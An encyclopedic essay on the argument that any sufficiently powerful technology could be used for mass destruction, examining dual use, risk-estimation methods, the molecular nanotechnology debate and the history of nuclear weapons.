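# The argument that any sufficiently powerful technology can be used for mass destruction

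## What the argument says, and what a feasibility assessment asks

Several writers on technology and catastrophe have argued that people can use any sufficiently powerful technology for mass destruction, however it works. The argument doesn't depend on a weapon design, so writers can apply it to technologies that nobody has built yet. Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, for instance, applied it to molecular manufacturing, the proposed use of machines to build products by placing molecules in exact positions. In this literature, "mass destruction" can mean the loss of one city or the extinction of humanity.

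In a feasibility assessment, an analyst starts with one particular harm and works out who, if anyone, could cause it, at what cost and with what chance of success. Disputes about dangerous technologies often mix the two kinds of reasoning. One side points to the power the technology would give and the other replies that nobody has shown how the attack would work, though both claims can be true.

### The steps of the argument

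The core of the argument is that the more a technology can do in good hands, the more damage its abuse is likely to cause. Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit presented this as a truism in *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a 1991 Foresight Institute text on nanotechnology.

1. The technology gives its users great control over matter, energy or information.
2. Its design does not fix its use, so the same control can serve helpful and harmful ends.
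3. Some people want to do great harm.
4. Therefore some of those people may use the technology to cause mass destruction.

A technology is usually called dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A truck, for example, can carry food or a bomb to a market. *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2008) describes the dilemma this creates for scientists, whose well-meant research may also help someone make a weapon. But showing that something is dual use establishes very little by itself. Armies need boots, for example, and Drexler and his co-authors list boots and warm clothes among the things with both peaceful and aggressive uses. *A note on the definition of “dual use”* (Forge, 2010) therefore proposed that the label should depend on whether people are actually able and willing to put a thing to bad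 ends, since the mere possibility of misuse is too easy a test.

The premise about hostile people is easier to support. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) expects that few groups will want a global catastrophe, but he points to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to wipe out everyone except its own few thousand members. The cult tried to make an anthrax weapon and carried out local attacks with a nerve agent. Hostile people also need not be fanatics. The Foresight Institute text notes that governments used nuclear weapons on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and chemical weapons on the Kurds in Iraq.

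The main difficulty with the argument is the meaning of "sufficiently powerful". If it means "able to destroy a city", the conclusion is true by definition and we learn nothing about any real technology. If it means something looser, such as "able to transform medicine or industry", the conclusion is a substantive claim that could be false. Printing, for example, transformed Europe but cannot be used to destroy a city.

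A technology that could level a city may never be used to do so, and the argument leaves out who can get the technology and who can stop them. Access is the number of people or organisations that can obtain and use a capability. Hundreds of millions of people can get and drive a car, but very few can get and fly an airliner. Money, skill and equipment all limit access, and a new technique may remove one of these limits but leave the others.

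The offence–defence balance describes how hard it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. A child can break a window with a stone, for example, but it would be expensive for a householder to stop every stone. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe extend the idea from weapons to knowledge in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They draw on the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that publishing software code tends to help defenders because programmers learn of the flaws and repair them. An army that published the location of its land mines, however, would mostly help its enemy. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that other writers use the term for the damage an attack does or for the incentive to strike. An easy attack may do little damage, so a technology can favour offence in one sense but not in another.

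*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) combines dual use, access and the offence-defence balance into one rule. Societies should spread a dual-use technology widely where it favours defence, and restrict it where it favours offence and the harm would be catastrophic. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires finding out which side a technology favours, which the general argument does not do.

All of this concerns deliberate misuse to cause harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include loss of control over a system, and from systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. A car, for example, can kill because its brakes fail, because its driver deliberately steers into a crowd, or because driverless software takes it onto the pavement. Better brakes would not stop the driver who intends to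 kill. Similarly, proof that a disaster will not happen by accident does not rule out someone causing it on purpose, because that person supplies planning and effort that chance does not.

### Four readings of the conclusion

The conclusion that some people "may" cause mass destruction can vary greatly in strength, and people who appear to agree on it often hold different versions.

| Reading | What someone must add to the steps | How much technical detail it takes |
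|---|---|---|
| Misuse is possible | At least one harmful use exists, of whatever size | Hardly any |
| Misuse on a massive scale is possible if the technology performs as promised | The promised control is of a kind that can destroy | Some: what the promise covers |
| Misuse is likely | People will build the technology, and someone hostile will obtain it, try, and get past the defences | A great deal |
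| The danger outweighs the benefit | An estimate of the benefits, and a way to weigh them against the harm | A great deal, plus a moral judgement |

Pierre Curie's Nobel lecture shows how little technical knowledge someone needs to claim that a technology could be misused. In *Radioactive substances, especially radium*, Curie (1905) described two general hypotheses about the source of radium's energy: radium might capture some unknown radiation from space, or its atoms might be slowly turning into other elements. He thought the second idea more fruitful, but the theory was young. He still warned that radium could become very dangerous in criminal hands, and he compared it with Alfred Nobel's explosives, which had made great works possible but had also served "great criminals who are leading the peoples towards war". The lecture contains no hint of a bomb. The injuries it describes are a sore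 that appears two weeks after someone carries radium in a pocket and, after longer exposure, paralysis and death. Curie then added that he expected humanity to gain more good than harm from new discoveries. This was consistent with his warning, because misuse can be possible without the danger outweighing the benefit.

The conditional reading is appealing in debate because it takes its technical premise from the technology's promoters. Someone who promises a machine that can build almost anything can hardly deny that it could build weapons, and the critic doesn't have to show that the machine will work. The inference still depends on what the technology is promised to do. For example, a filter that cleaned a whole city's water would be impressive, but it would not give anyone the means to poison the city.

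The other weakness is that people tend to forget the "if". Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, a critique of ethical debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement, describes sentences that begin with a merely possible future and end by treating it as inevitable. One of his examples starts with the legitimate conditional that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. The shortened version implies that anyone who doubts the research will succeed is an accomplice to murder. Nordmann also separates physical possibility, meaning what the laws of nature allow, from technical possibility, meaning what humans can build, and a weapon has to be possible in both senses.

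To show that a danger is likely and not just possible, someone has to show that people will build the technology. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit treat this as another truism: in a competitive world, people will almost surely develop any reasonably cheap technology with enormous commercial, medical and military uses. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise such thinking in the study of extinction risks as an apparent commitment to technological determinism, the view that technology advances on its own course whatever societies choose. Even if the technology is built, a general argument usually gives the direction of an effect without its size. In *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a 2024 catalogue of arguments about existential risk, the research project AI Impacts raises this objection to the argument that destructive projects have always been short of willing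 helpers and that AI could end the shortage. That argument would hold whether the risk rose from one in a billion to two in a billion or from 1% to 50%.

Some writers try to reach the strongest reading of the argument without settling the probability. *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* argues that the consequences of a nuclear attack by terrorists would be so overwhelming that it matters relatively little, in deciding how to respond, whether the likelihood is 1% or 20%. The article is aimed at the political scientist John Mueller, who disagrees. Its reasoning can help a government decide whether to take the threat seriously, but not which precautions to choose, because a twentyfold difference in likelihood means a twentyfold difference in expected deaths, and so in what a precaution is worth.

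Cremer and Kemp argue that analysts often hide moral assumptions in their definitions and in expected-value sums, which multiply the value of an outcome by its probability. Two analysts with the same technical facts will balance benefits and risks differently if one counts trillions of possible future people and the other counts only people alive now.

### A chain of steps

According to *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017), analysts usually assess the risk of an attack by writing down a scenario in reasonable detail and estimating its likelihood and consequences, which they commonly multiply together. In one such scenario, a group has to buy nuclear material on the black market through contacts in Eastern Europe, ship it along drug-smuggling routes to a haven in the Middle East, build a crude bomb there and take it to a nearby capital, and failure at any stage ends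 the attempt.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a group planning an attack must raise the money, buy the parts, make the device work, escape detection and deliver it. Give each step a 30% chance of success and assume that the steps are independent, so that success at one leaves the chances at the others unchanged. Then the chance that a single attempt succeeds is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.3⁵ = 0.00243,

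or about 0.24%, roughly one in 400. (Many people trying over many years would raise the chance that someone succeeds, which is a separate calculation.) The figure is very sensitive to facts about the world.

| New fact | Chance for one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24% |
| A shop sells the parts openly, so buying them is certain to succeed | 0.81% |
| The group has two independent ways to deliver the device, each with a 30% chance | 0.41% |
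| A new tool doubles the chance at every step, to 60% | 7.8% |
| Raising the money turns out to be a sign of a capable group, whose chance at each later step is 60% | 3.9% |
| A better detector cuts the chance of escaping notice to 3% | 0.024% |

Help with every step can matter far more than a breakthrough at one step. Doubling every step multiplies the result by 32, while removing one obstacle altogether only slightly more than triples it.

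The number of steps matters just as much. In a University of Ottawa paper, Kwok reports that Michael Levi divided a terrorist nuclear attack into 20 steps. Kwok also reports Mueller's inference that a group's chance of completing them all could be close to nil. That chance depends on the odds at each step. With a 90% chance of success at each step, a group would complete all 20 about 12% of the time, but with a 50% chance it would do so about once in a million attempts.

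The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is so error-prone that he calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. After Trump cleared four of them, the method implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets put his chances at 74%. Yudkowsky argues that people fail to raise their estimates for later steps on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, forget that there may be other routes, and avoid figures near 100%, so a sceptic can shrink any probability by listing more steps. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) drew the same criticism, replied that he had made each probability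 conditional on the earlier steps and had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. The method is ordinary probability theory, so Kaufman seems right to defend it, though Yudkowsky also seems right that people easily misapply it.

Estimating the probability of each step is harder, because there are no past nuclear attacks by terrorists to count, as insurers count road accidents. Downes and Hobbs discuss a model by Matthew Bunn, who put the yearly chance that a group would look for nuclear material on the black market at about 30%, and its chance of getting any at 20%. Bunn acknowledged that he had only two groups to go on, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and that neither had succeeded. Expert estimates of the yearly probability of an attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two. Attackers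 also adapt to defences. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but terrorists switched to other attacks, and when researchers counted those, the overall effect was close to neutral. An analyst who models only the blocked route will therefore overestimate how much the defence helps.

The result also depends on what counts as success. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes his team's study of whether an AI could exterminate humanity. The team did not consider whether an AI would try. Only extinction counted as success, so a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would fail, because more than 800,000 would survive. Such a pathogen would still be a means of mass destruction by any ordinary definition. The team found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not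 impossible. Vermeer rejected shutting AI down, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits.

### Two opposite errors

It is a mistake to treat an unproved mechanism as proof of safety. In 1905 nobody could have described how to build a nuclear weapon, but anyone who concluded that Curie had nothing to worry about would have been wrong within forty years. A missing mechanism is some evidence of safety when many competent people have searched for one and failed, but almost none when nobody has looked or the technology is still changing quickly. Bengio and colleagues say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

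The opposite mistake is to treat a conceivable harm as a probable one. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit worried about abuse, but they pointed out in 1991 that nerve gas had existed for decades and was not difficult to make, yet no terrorists had destroyed a city with it. A few years later Aum Shinrikyo killed people in cities with a nerve agent, which showed that the threat had been real. But the attacks fell far short of mass destruction, even though the group had money, scientists and the will to kill.

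Numerical estimates of a danger are less reliable than they seem, because a long chain of guesses can make it look negligible and a couple of bold guesses can make it look imminent. Downes and Hobbs conclude that a single figure for the risk of nuclear terrorism misleads more than it informs. They recommend that analysts compare their models step by step, find where they disagree, and research those points.

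## Molecular nanotechnology: from runaway machines to deliberate weapons

Nobody has built a molecular manufacturing system, so warnings about one cannot be based on a finished design. Eric Drexler, the technology's best-known advocate, also gave the most famous warning, that tiny machines might escape and multiply until they had consumed the living world. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that this could not happen by accident, but that people could still use the technology to make terrible weapons.

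### How molecular manufacturing would work

Chemists usually make a substance by mixing ingredients and letting the molecules collide at random. In molecular manufacturing, a machine would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and press it there so that a bond forms only there, a process called mechanosynthesis. Other machines would then join the small pieces into larger ones. In *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), the notes of an interview by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Drexler describes the finished system as a "nanofactory" the size of a desktop machine or larger. It would take in simple molecules containing elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and turn them into whatever product a data file specified, much as a 3D printer does. Drexler now prefers the name atomically precise manufacturing, which means roughly the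 same thing.

He also explains how fast it might run. If molecular parts sit one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) apart on a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres per second, 100 million of them pass each second. Drexler divides this by 100 to be cautious, which leaves a million operations per second for each device. But a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and a single device placing one atom at a time would need

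5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10⁶ = 5 × 10¹⁹ seconds,

or more than a trillion years. In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed to build a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. At a million atoms per second each, that would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once. Nobody could make so many one by one, so the machines would have to help make more machines. If their number doubled each round, one device would become 5 × 10¹⁵ in about 52 rounds. Phoenix and Drexler call this exponential manufacturing. It would make the products cheap, and it also gave rise to the fear of runaway machines.

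### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that brought these ideas to the public, Drexler pictured tiny "assemblers" that copy themselves much as bacteria do. He imagined one that takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 68 billion assemblers. If the doubling continued, they would outweigh the Earth within two days, though Drexler pointed out that their bottle of chemicals would run out long before that.

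In the "grey goo" scenario, self-replicating machines are no longer confined to a container. If they could feed on living matter, they would run out of food only when they had eaten all of it. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones, spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He also warned that artificial plants could crowd out real ones even if their leaves were no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s.

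The physicist Freeman Dyson had already discussed machines that multiply in a 1972 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He expected people to build an "egg machine" that would grow into a whole industrial complex. He thought it could end poverty if people used it wisely and lead quickly to ecological disaster if they did not. He assumed that the machines would stay under human control, so he was warning about misuse.

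In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Robert Freitas renamed the scenario "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment, and tried to calculate how fast it could happen. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it releases heat, which would make a fast-growing swarm detectable. Freitas estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need some 20 months to consume the environment. That would still be a catastrophe, but it would leave far more time to respond than a few days. The public mostly heard the frightening version, through Bill Joy's 2000 essay in *Wired* and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*.

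### Why a factory would not run away

Phoenix and Drexler replied in *Safe exponential manufacturing*, which the journal *Nanotechnology* published in June 2004. Phoenix was then director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small non-profit that studied the effects of molecular manufacturing. He and Drexler compared what a machine would need to multiply in the wild with what a factory needs to make things.

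A wild replicator has to move because it soon uses up the material around it, whereas a factory can stay on a table while people bring material to it. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), a newspaper article from the same month, Drexler wished he had described the factory sooner. People might then have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, no more mobile than a desktop printer.

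A wild replicator also has to carry a complete description of itself and a computer that can read it. A factory can instead receive its instructions from outside, and it stops working when the instructions stop. In one version of this, which Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, the machines depend on transmitted commands.

A replicator feeding on soil, wood or flesh would also have to break down these messy mixtures into usable molecules. A factory wouldn't need this ability because it would run on purified chemicals. Designers could go further and make the factory depend on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature.

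Phoenix and Drexler used a blacksmith's tools to show that a system can help make a copy of itself without being able to reproduce on its own. A smith can use a hammer, tongs and an anvil to make another set of tools, but the tools need the smith, a hot forge and a supply of iron. Similarly, a nanofactory could make the parts of a second nanofactory if someone supplied the plans, materials and energy. A machine removed from the nanofactory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), the press release for the paper.

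Runaway replication therefore could not happen by accident. An accident can break a machine or make it produce the wrong thing, but it would not supply mobility, a stored self-description and a way to break down raw materials all at once. Living things acquire new abilities through small inherited changes over many generations, but Phoenix and Drexler pointed out that a factory need not be able to mutate in this way. Someone would have to design a runaway replicator on purpose, which would be very difficult and bring little gain. Phoenix and Drexler thought that governments could and should prohibit it.

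The argument is convincing about factories, but it does not show that everyone will choose to build them. Drexler agreed that no physical law forbids runaway replicators. Under the Foresight Institute's guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft in 1999 and 2000, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Such a rule is necessary only if somebody might build a replicator that can. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), Phoenix has argued that someone will probably try to make grey goo eventually. He therefore kept grey goo on his list of dangers, but as a possible form of deliberate misuse.

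### Why ordinary weapons worried them more

Phoenix and Drexler's second claim was that "deliberate human use of powerful systems can lead to serious trouble". They expected the trouble to come from weapons that do not copy themselves, which they thought would be more efficient and more dangerous than replicators.

A self-copying weapon has to carry the machinery and instructions to copy itself, along with equipment to process whatever material it finds. These take up space and design effort that could have gone into doing damage. A weapon made in a factory can be simpler and more effective, and the factory can produce as many as its owner wants. Such weapons would also be easier to build and more likely to attract funding, since an army has little use for a weapon that might consume its own country.

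The speed of production would matter as much as the weapons themselves. *Nanosystems* proposes production systems that double their own capacity in less than 10,000 seconds. If that figure is right and there is enough energy, material and cooling, one factory could become a million after 20 doublings, or about two and a third days. A country that developed this technology a week before its rivals could gain an enormous lead in arms production, and the rivals would have a reason to attack before it did. Phoenix told GiveWell's researchers that he could imagine an arms race, or one nation using force to stop another from getting the technology. The researchers guessed that the most worrying products would include new kinds of drones and cheap centrifuges for enriching uranium. They added that individuals or small groups might also be able to mass-produce weapons. The Center for Responsible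 Nanotechnology also considered an unstable arms race a much more serious problem than grey goo.

Phoenix and Drexler saw no simple technical solution to the deliberate use of nanotechnology for weapons. Engineers can prevent runaway replication by leaving out an ability that a factory doesn't need. But they can't leave out the ability to make light frames, strong motors and small computers, because people also want those for peaceful products.

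Drexler has since suggested a partial solution. In the 2015 interview, he said the most effective safeguard would be "restricted" nanofactories, which could make only a narrow range of products. Converting one into a weapons factory would require tools about as capable as an unrestricted nanofactory, and anyone with those tools would hardly need the conversion. Restricted nanofactories could do a lot to limit access for criminals and small groups, but would do little about a government that built an unrestricted factory of its own. Drexler called ensuring that people create only safe nanofactories mainly an institutional problem, and said that current policy had no effective way to restrict independent development.

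The claim about weapons does not depend on which design engineers choose. Drexler first pictured a swarm of assemblers and later a box on a desk, but either would give its owner cheap, fast and versatile production, which is all the claim requires. It is an example of the conditional reading of the general argument, which holds that misuse on a massive scale is possible if the technology performs as promised.

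It is harder to say how much the technology would add to existing dangers. Ordinary factories already make weapons that can destroy cities. Molecular manufacturing would make production faster and might give more people access to it, but some obstacles would remain. For example, a bomb maker with a nanofactory would still need uranium, because rearranging atoms does not turn one element into another. Defenders would have nanofactories too, and nobody yet knows whether they or the attackers would gain more.

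### Smalley's objection

The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), thought Drexler's tiny robots would never exist to be misused. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a 2001 article in Scientific American, he asked how soon the world would see them and replied, "The simple answer is never."

He had two main reasons, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. To control a chemical reaction, he argued, a machine would have to control all the atoms around the place where the bond forms, and it would need a separate finger for each of them. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they could not all fit into such a small space. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off.

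Drexler answered in an open letter, and the two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Baum (2003) introduced their four letters there in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed any fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay attached to their neighbours without being held. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, have no fingers either.

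Smalley responded to the comparison by arguing that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Living things produce wood, flesh and bone, he wrote, but they cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He asked how a machine with these limits could build a laser or a radio. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to explain it.

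Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the ingredients together, as water does in a cell. They would also prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping apart molecules that should not react. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the ingredients or make something else. He added that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without biology.

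Smalley was not persuaded. He agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules together and get a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He said the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list". He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of scaring children with stories about monsters.

Drexler was right about the fingers, since molecular machines in every living cell build precise structures without them. Smalley's point about the short list was much stronger. A factory needs many reliable reactions, and a few successes would not show that the rest exist. Drexler relied on the calculations in *Nanosystems*, which he said had withstood a decade of scrutiny, but neither man had experiments showing how long the list was. Smalley also wrote that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy amounted to a silent admission that the idea could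 not work. That doesn't follow, because a person can fail to solve a problem that has a solution.

Smalley believed talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler thought false reassurance would cause a backlash. He also wrote that in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament". By 2015 he was advising nations to develop it openly and together.

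If Smalley was right, the claim about weapons loses its basis, because nobody can misuse a capability that cannot exist. Smalley denied that the machine could produce very much, whereas Phoenix and Drexler answered the fear of grey goo by changing the machine but keeping what it could produce.

Some possibilities lie between the two positions. Smalley accepted that a machine using something like enzymes in water could do precise chemistry. Its products would resemble those of living things, so misuse would be more likely to involve poisons and germs than fleets of drones. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, suggested to GiveWell's researchers that molecular manufacturing would be feasible only with a limited range of materials. Limits on what a factory could make would weaken the case that its owner could cause mass destruction.

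### What the official reviews concluded

In a joint 2004 report on nanotechnology, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering dismissed molecular manufacturing because they had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed journals that such machines were possible. They also found no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or in industry. This conclusion was milder than Smalley's "never", but GiveWell's researchers found little support for it. Only two pages of the report covered the subject, and their sources were the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. The criticism also seemed to concern the small assemblers of *Engines of Creation*, which Drexler had already replaced with factories.

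Freitas and Merkle report that a 2003 bill in the US House of Representatives called for a study of, among other things, safety standards for self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The final law required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible as a way of making materials and devices.

In the resulting review, a US National Academy of Sciences committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them. It concluded that nobody could yet predict such a system's range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency, and it recommended funding experiments. This was more useful than either man's certainty, because these factors determine how much a nanofactory could make.

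### Where the technology stands

Some of those experiments have now been done. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe how they built small carbon structures by mechanical positioning. The team, at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, includes Freitas and Merkle. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally images a surface by moving a fine tip across it and measuring a tiny electric current. In the team's modified version, tall molecules standing on one surface act as the tips, and the researchers build on a silicon chip held above them.

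They first remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves a reactive site. Next they strip a protective iodine atom from one of the tall molecules to expose a pair of carbon atoms at its end. They line the molecule up with the site and close the gap in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the surfaces apart, the carbon pair breaks away from the tall molecule and stays on the chip. The current is off during the transfer, so mechanical force alone drives the reaction.

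Nine such transfers produced an X of 18 carbon atoms. The researchers also added a second pair of carbon atoms to a pair already in place, making a previously unreported four-carbon structure. Success rates ranged from 84% (27 of 32 attempts) to 97% (71 of 73), depending on the step.

These results count against Smalley's prediction that pushing molecules together would usually give the wrong reaction, since the intended reaction usually occurred, without water or enzymes. But the work took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero and used only one kind of building block, so the list of reliable reactions is still short. Preparing the site was also essential, because on bare silicon the same kind of transfer gives a wide mixture of products, closer to what Smalley expected.

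A factory would need far greater reliability. Cowie and colleagues achieved a 93% success rate for placing a single carbon pair. At that rate, with no way to correct errors, nine placements in a row would all succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row about once in 1,400 tries. A kilogram of carbon would take more than 10²⁵ placements. In his letters to Smalley, Drexler promised steps as reliable as the switching operations in a computer, at a rate of millions per second. The Canadian team also has to move to a fresh tall molecule for each transfer, and its apparatus cannot make another apparatus.

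Other recent work is also a long way from a nanofactory. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can move individual molecules to build custom materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Popa reports in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (2026) that the company Atomic Machines has raised $250 million for a system that builds tiny machines directly from computer code. Despite the company's name, these are micro-machines, much larger than the molecular parts Drexler had in mind.

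The statistician Cosma Shalizi found *Engines of Creation* convincing when he read it around 1990. In July 2026, he wrote in his online notebook *Nanotechnology* that molecular technology exists and keeps improving, but has not developed along Drexler's lines. Even people Drexler inspired have ended up with methods that look more like wet chemistry than clockwork. Shalizi still thought the idea had been worth pursuing.

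Nobody has a nanofactory to misuse yet, so the claim about weapons depends on one being built. There would probably be some warning before that happened. The specialists GiveWell's researchers interviewed in 2015 thought a sudden jump in dangerous capability was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless a government developed the technology in secret. They disagreed about how plausible a secret project was.

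## Nuclear weapons: what if they had been easy to make?

Nuclear weapons, unlike nanofactories, exist, and the United States destroyed two cities with them in 1945. Few people have ever been able to use them for mass destruction, largely because a bomb needs a material that is very difficult to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked what would have happened if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. His question continues an older line of thought, in which the danger comes from powerful technology in general and the bomb is only the most obvious example.

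### Von Neumann and the size of the Earth

The mathematician John von Neumann had contributed to the work at Los Alamos, one of his computers had played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb, and he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when Fortune magazine published his article *Can we survive technology?* in June 1955. Yet von Neumann (1955) traced the crisis of his time to a broader cause than the bomb, which was that technology's reach was growing while the Earth stayed the same size.

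The industrial revolution had given people cheaper energy, better means of control and faster communications. They mostly used these to do bigger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because people still think and react at much the same speed as their ancestors. Their businesses, armies and empires therefore spread over larger areas. This expansion absorbed the strains while there was room for it, but by the 1940s the room was running out. Von Neumann wrote that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to be viable military units, and that modern aircraft and nuclear weapons would soon make every country too small.

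Von Neumann took climate control just as seriously. He thought people might spread a very thin layer of coloured material over polar ice to make it reflect less sunlight and melt, at a cost comparable to that of a railway system. A change in the Arctic could alter the weather in temperate countries, and anyone who knew how to improve one region's climate would also know how to ruin another's. He had no design for a climate weapon, and he called possible forms of climatic warfare "as yet unimagined". He believed that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could destabilise the world, and he described the danger of technological power in general as "intrinsic".

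That is nearly the general argument itself, and it made von Neumann pessimistic about bans. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together, he wrote, that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". People have proposed using nuclear explosives, for example, to push an asteroid off course. He wrote that governments that tried to keep military science apart from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would also have to cover the whole world, because whoever broke it would gain a military advantage. But an authority strong enough to enforce such a ban would already have solved the international problems that made it necessary. He also thought that industrial societies were too attached to invention to give it up unless the disasters they feared had already happened.

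He would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that people would do it. The only safeguard he saw was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 economics paper, cites his argument to support the view that nobody can assume faster science will benefit humanity.

### A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard, who went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more reactions. Bostrom retells this story in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), then imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion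 by passing an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery secret, as he did with the real chain reaction. He would have had to persuade the physicists most likely to make the same discovery to stop publishing. Few would have agreed without knowing why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Either way, physics would have kept advancing until any inventive student could work it out.

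With Albert Einstein's help, he might have persuaded the US government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. But the government could not justify the ban without hinting at the reason for it. It would have to close university physics departments, and the dismissed physicists would try to guess what the danger was. Some would guess correctly and tell their colleagues, to impress them or to protest against the ban. Laboratory staff would accidentally reveal information, spies would take the secret abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it for themselves.

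After the first few cities were destroyed, governments would try to confiscate the ingredients. They could not take away metal without ending civilisation. They could ban glass, but pieces of it would lie around for years, and people would hide batteries before the police arrived. Meanwhile, extortionists, fanatics and the curious would keep destroying cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble another bomb, but the knowledge survives, so people could make the bombs again if they rebuilt.

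The story assumes that such a weapon is possible, without giving any reason to think so, and works out the consequences. Still, it shows two different ways that controls can fail. Secrecy and research bans would eventually fail for almost any discovery that many people could make independently. Confiscation fails in this particular case because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere.

### Why the real bomb was hard to get

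Secrecy failed in real life too. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States used one. Spies helped, but according to Bostrom the Soviet project would have succeeded within another year or two without them. In the late 1970s an American magazine, The Progressive, published secrets of the hydrogen bomb even though the Department of Energy went to court to stop it. Neither leak allowed amateurs to build nuclear weapons, because building one also takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

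These materials are called fissile because their atoms can keep a fast chain reaction going. When a neutron splits an atom of uranium-235, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. But less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by a tiny difference in mass. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, and making it takes a nuclear reactor and a plant to extract it from the used fuel.

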